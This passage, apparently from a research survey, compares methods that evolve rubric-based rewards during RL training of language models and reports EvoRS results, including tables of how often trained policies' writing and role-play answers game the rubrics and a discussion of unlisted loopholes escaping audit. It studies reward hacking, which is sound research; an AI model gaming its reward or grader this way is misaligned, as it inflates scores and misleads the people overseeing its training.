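| Rubric Curriculum RL | Researchers, in advance | Every 100 steps (50 in health) | Frozen copy of the original model | In fiction, other models and human annotators |
| OnlineRubrics | o3-mini, from pairs of answers | Every step | GPT-4.1-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro with human-written criteria, and public benchmarks |
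| DR Tulu | GPT-4.1, from answers and search results | Every step | GPT-4.1-mini | Four public benchmarks with their own criteria |
| EvoRubrics | A generator trained with the policy | Every step | DeepSeek-V3.2 | The same judge, with the benchmarks' criteria |
| EvoRS | An agent, from answers and reward records | Every five steps, if a change passes a test | Qwen3.5-27B | Three other models and an audit for gaming |

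The last method, *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), lets an agent change the criteria, how the judge scores them, and how the scores are combined. *EvoRS* argues that changing the criteria alone is not enough. If a policy starts inventing statistics, a new criterion against unsupported claims may barely lower the overall score when the judge averages that criterion with many others. A separate penalty would lower the score more.

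Every five steps, the agent looks for a recurring failure in recent answers and their rewards, and proposes several changes to the reward. It then regrades the same recorded answers under the current reward and under each proposal. A proposal must correct the failure without disturbing the rewards of sound answers or erasing the reward differences within groups. If none does, the reward stays as it is. HarnessRL also tests its changes before adopting them, but it changes only the guidance and the rubric.

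The *EvoRS* team trained Qwen3-4B on writing and role-play, then counted how many answers showed known forms of gaming. They defined these forms before comparing the methods, hid them from the agent, and graded the answers without knowing which method had produced them. Quality is the average score from the three outside judges:

| Training | Writing quality | Writing answers with gaming | Role-play quality | Role-play answers with gaming |
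|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.9 | 7.7% | 60.9 | 6.1% |
| One fixed rubric per task | 56.3 | 13.8% | 59.9 | 7.4% |
| Fixed rubric per prompt | 56.5 | 14.7% | 60.0 | 8.5% |
| DR Tulu's evolving rubrics | 56.2 | 11.0% | 59.6 | 9.6% |
| EvoRS | 57.0 | 6.5% | 65.7 | 5.3% |

In writing, DR Tulu's method led to less gaming than fixed rubrics, but still more than in the untrained model. In role-play, it led to more gaming than either fixed rubric. This is direct evidence that a policy can game criteria that change at every step, although the method was designed for research reports, where search results give the criteria a factual basis.

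Restricting EvoRS to changes in the criteria lowered role-play quality from 65.7 to 61.2, only slightly above the untrained model. Using the final reward system from the start gave 60.6, so the final design can't explain the whole gain. The order of the changes also seems to matter, perhaps because each one addressed a failure the policy had at that point. On writing tasks, the same restrictions lowered quality by less than a point.

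The audit counts only forms of gaming that the researchers listed beforehand. When the reward keeps closing known loopholes, the policy has the most to gain from an unlisted loophole, which the audit would miss. The outside judges might detect the resulting loss of quality, but *EvoRS* reports no human comparison of the answers.
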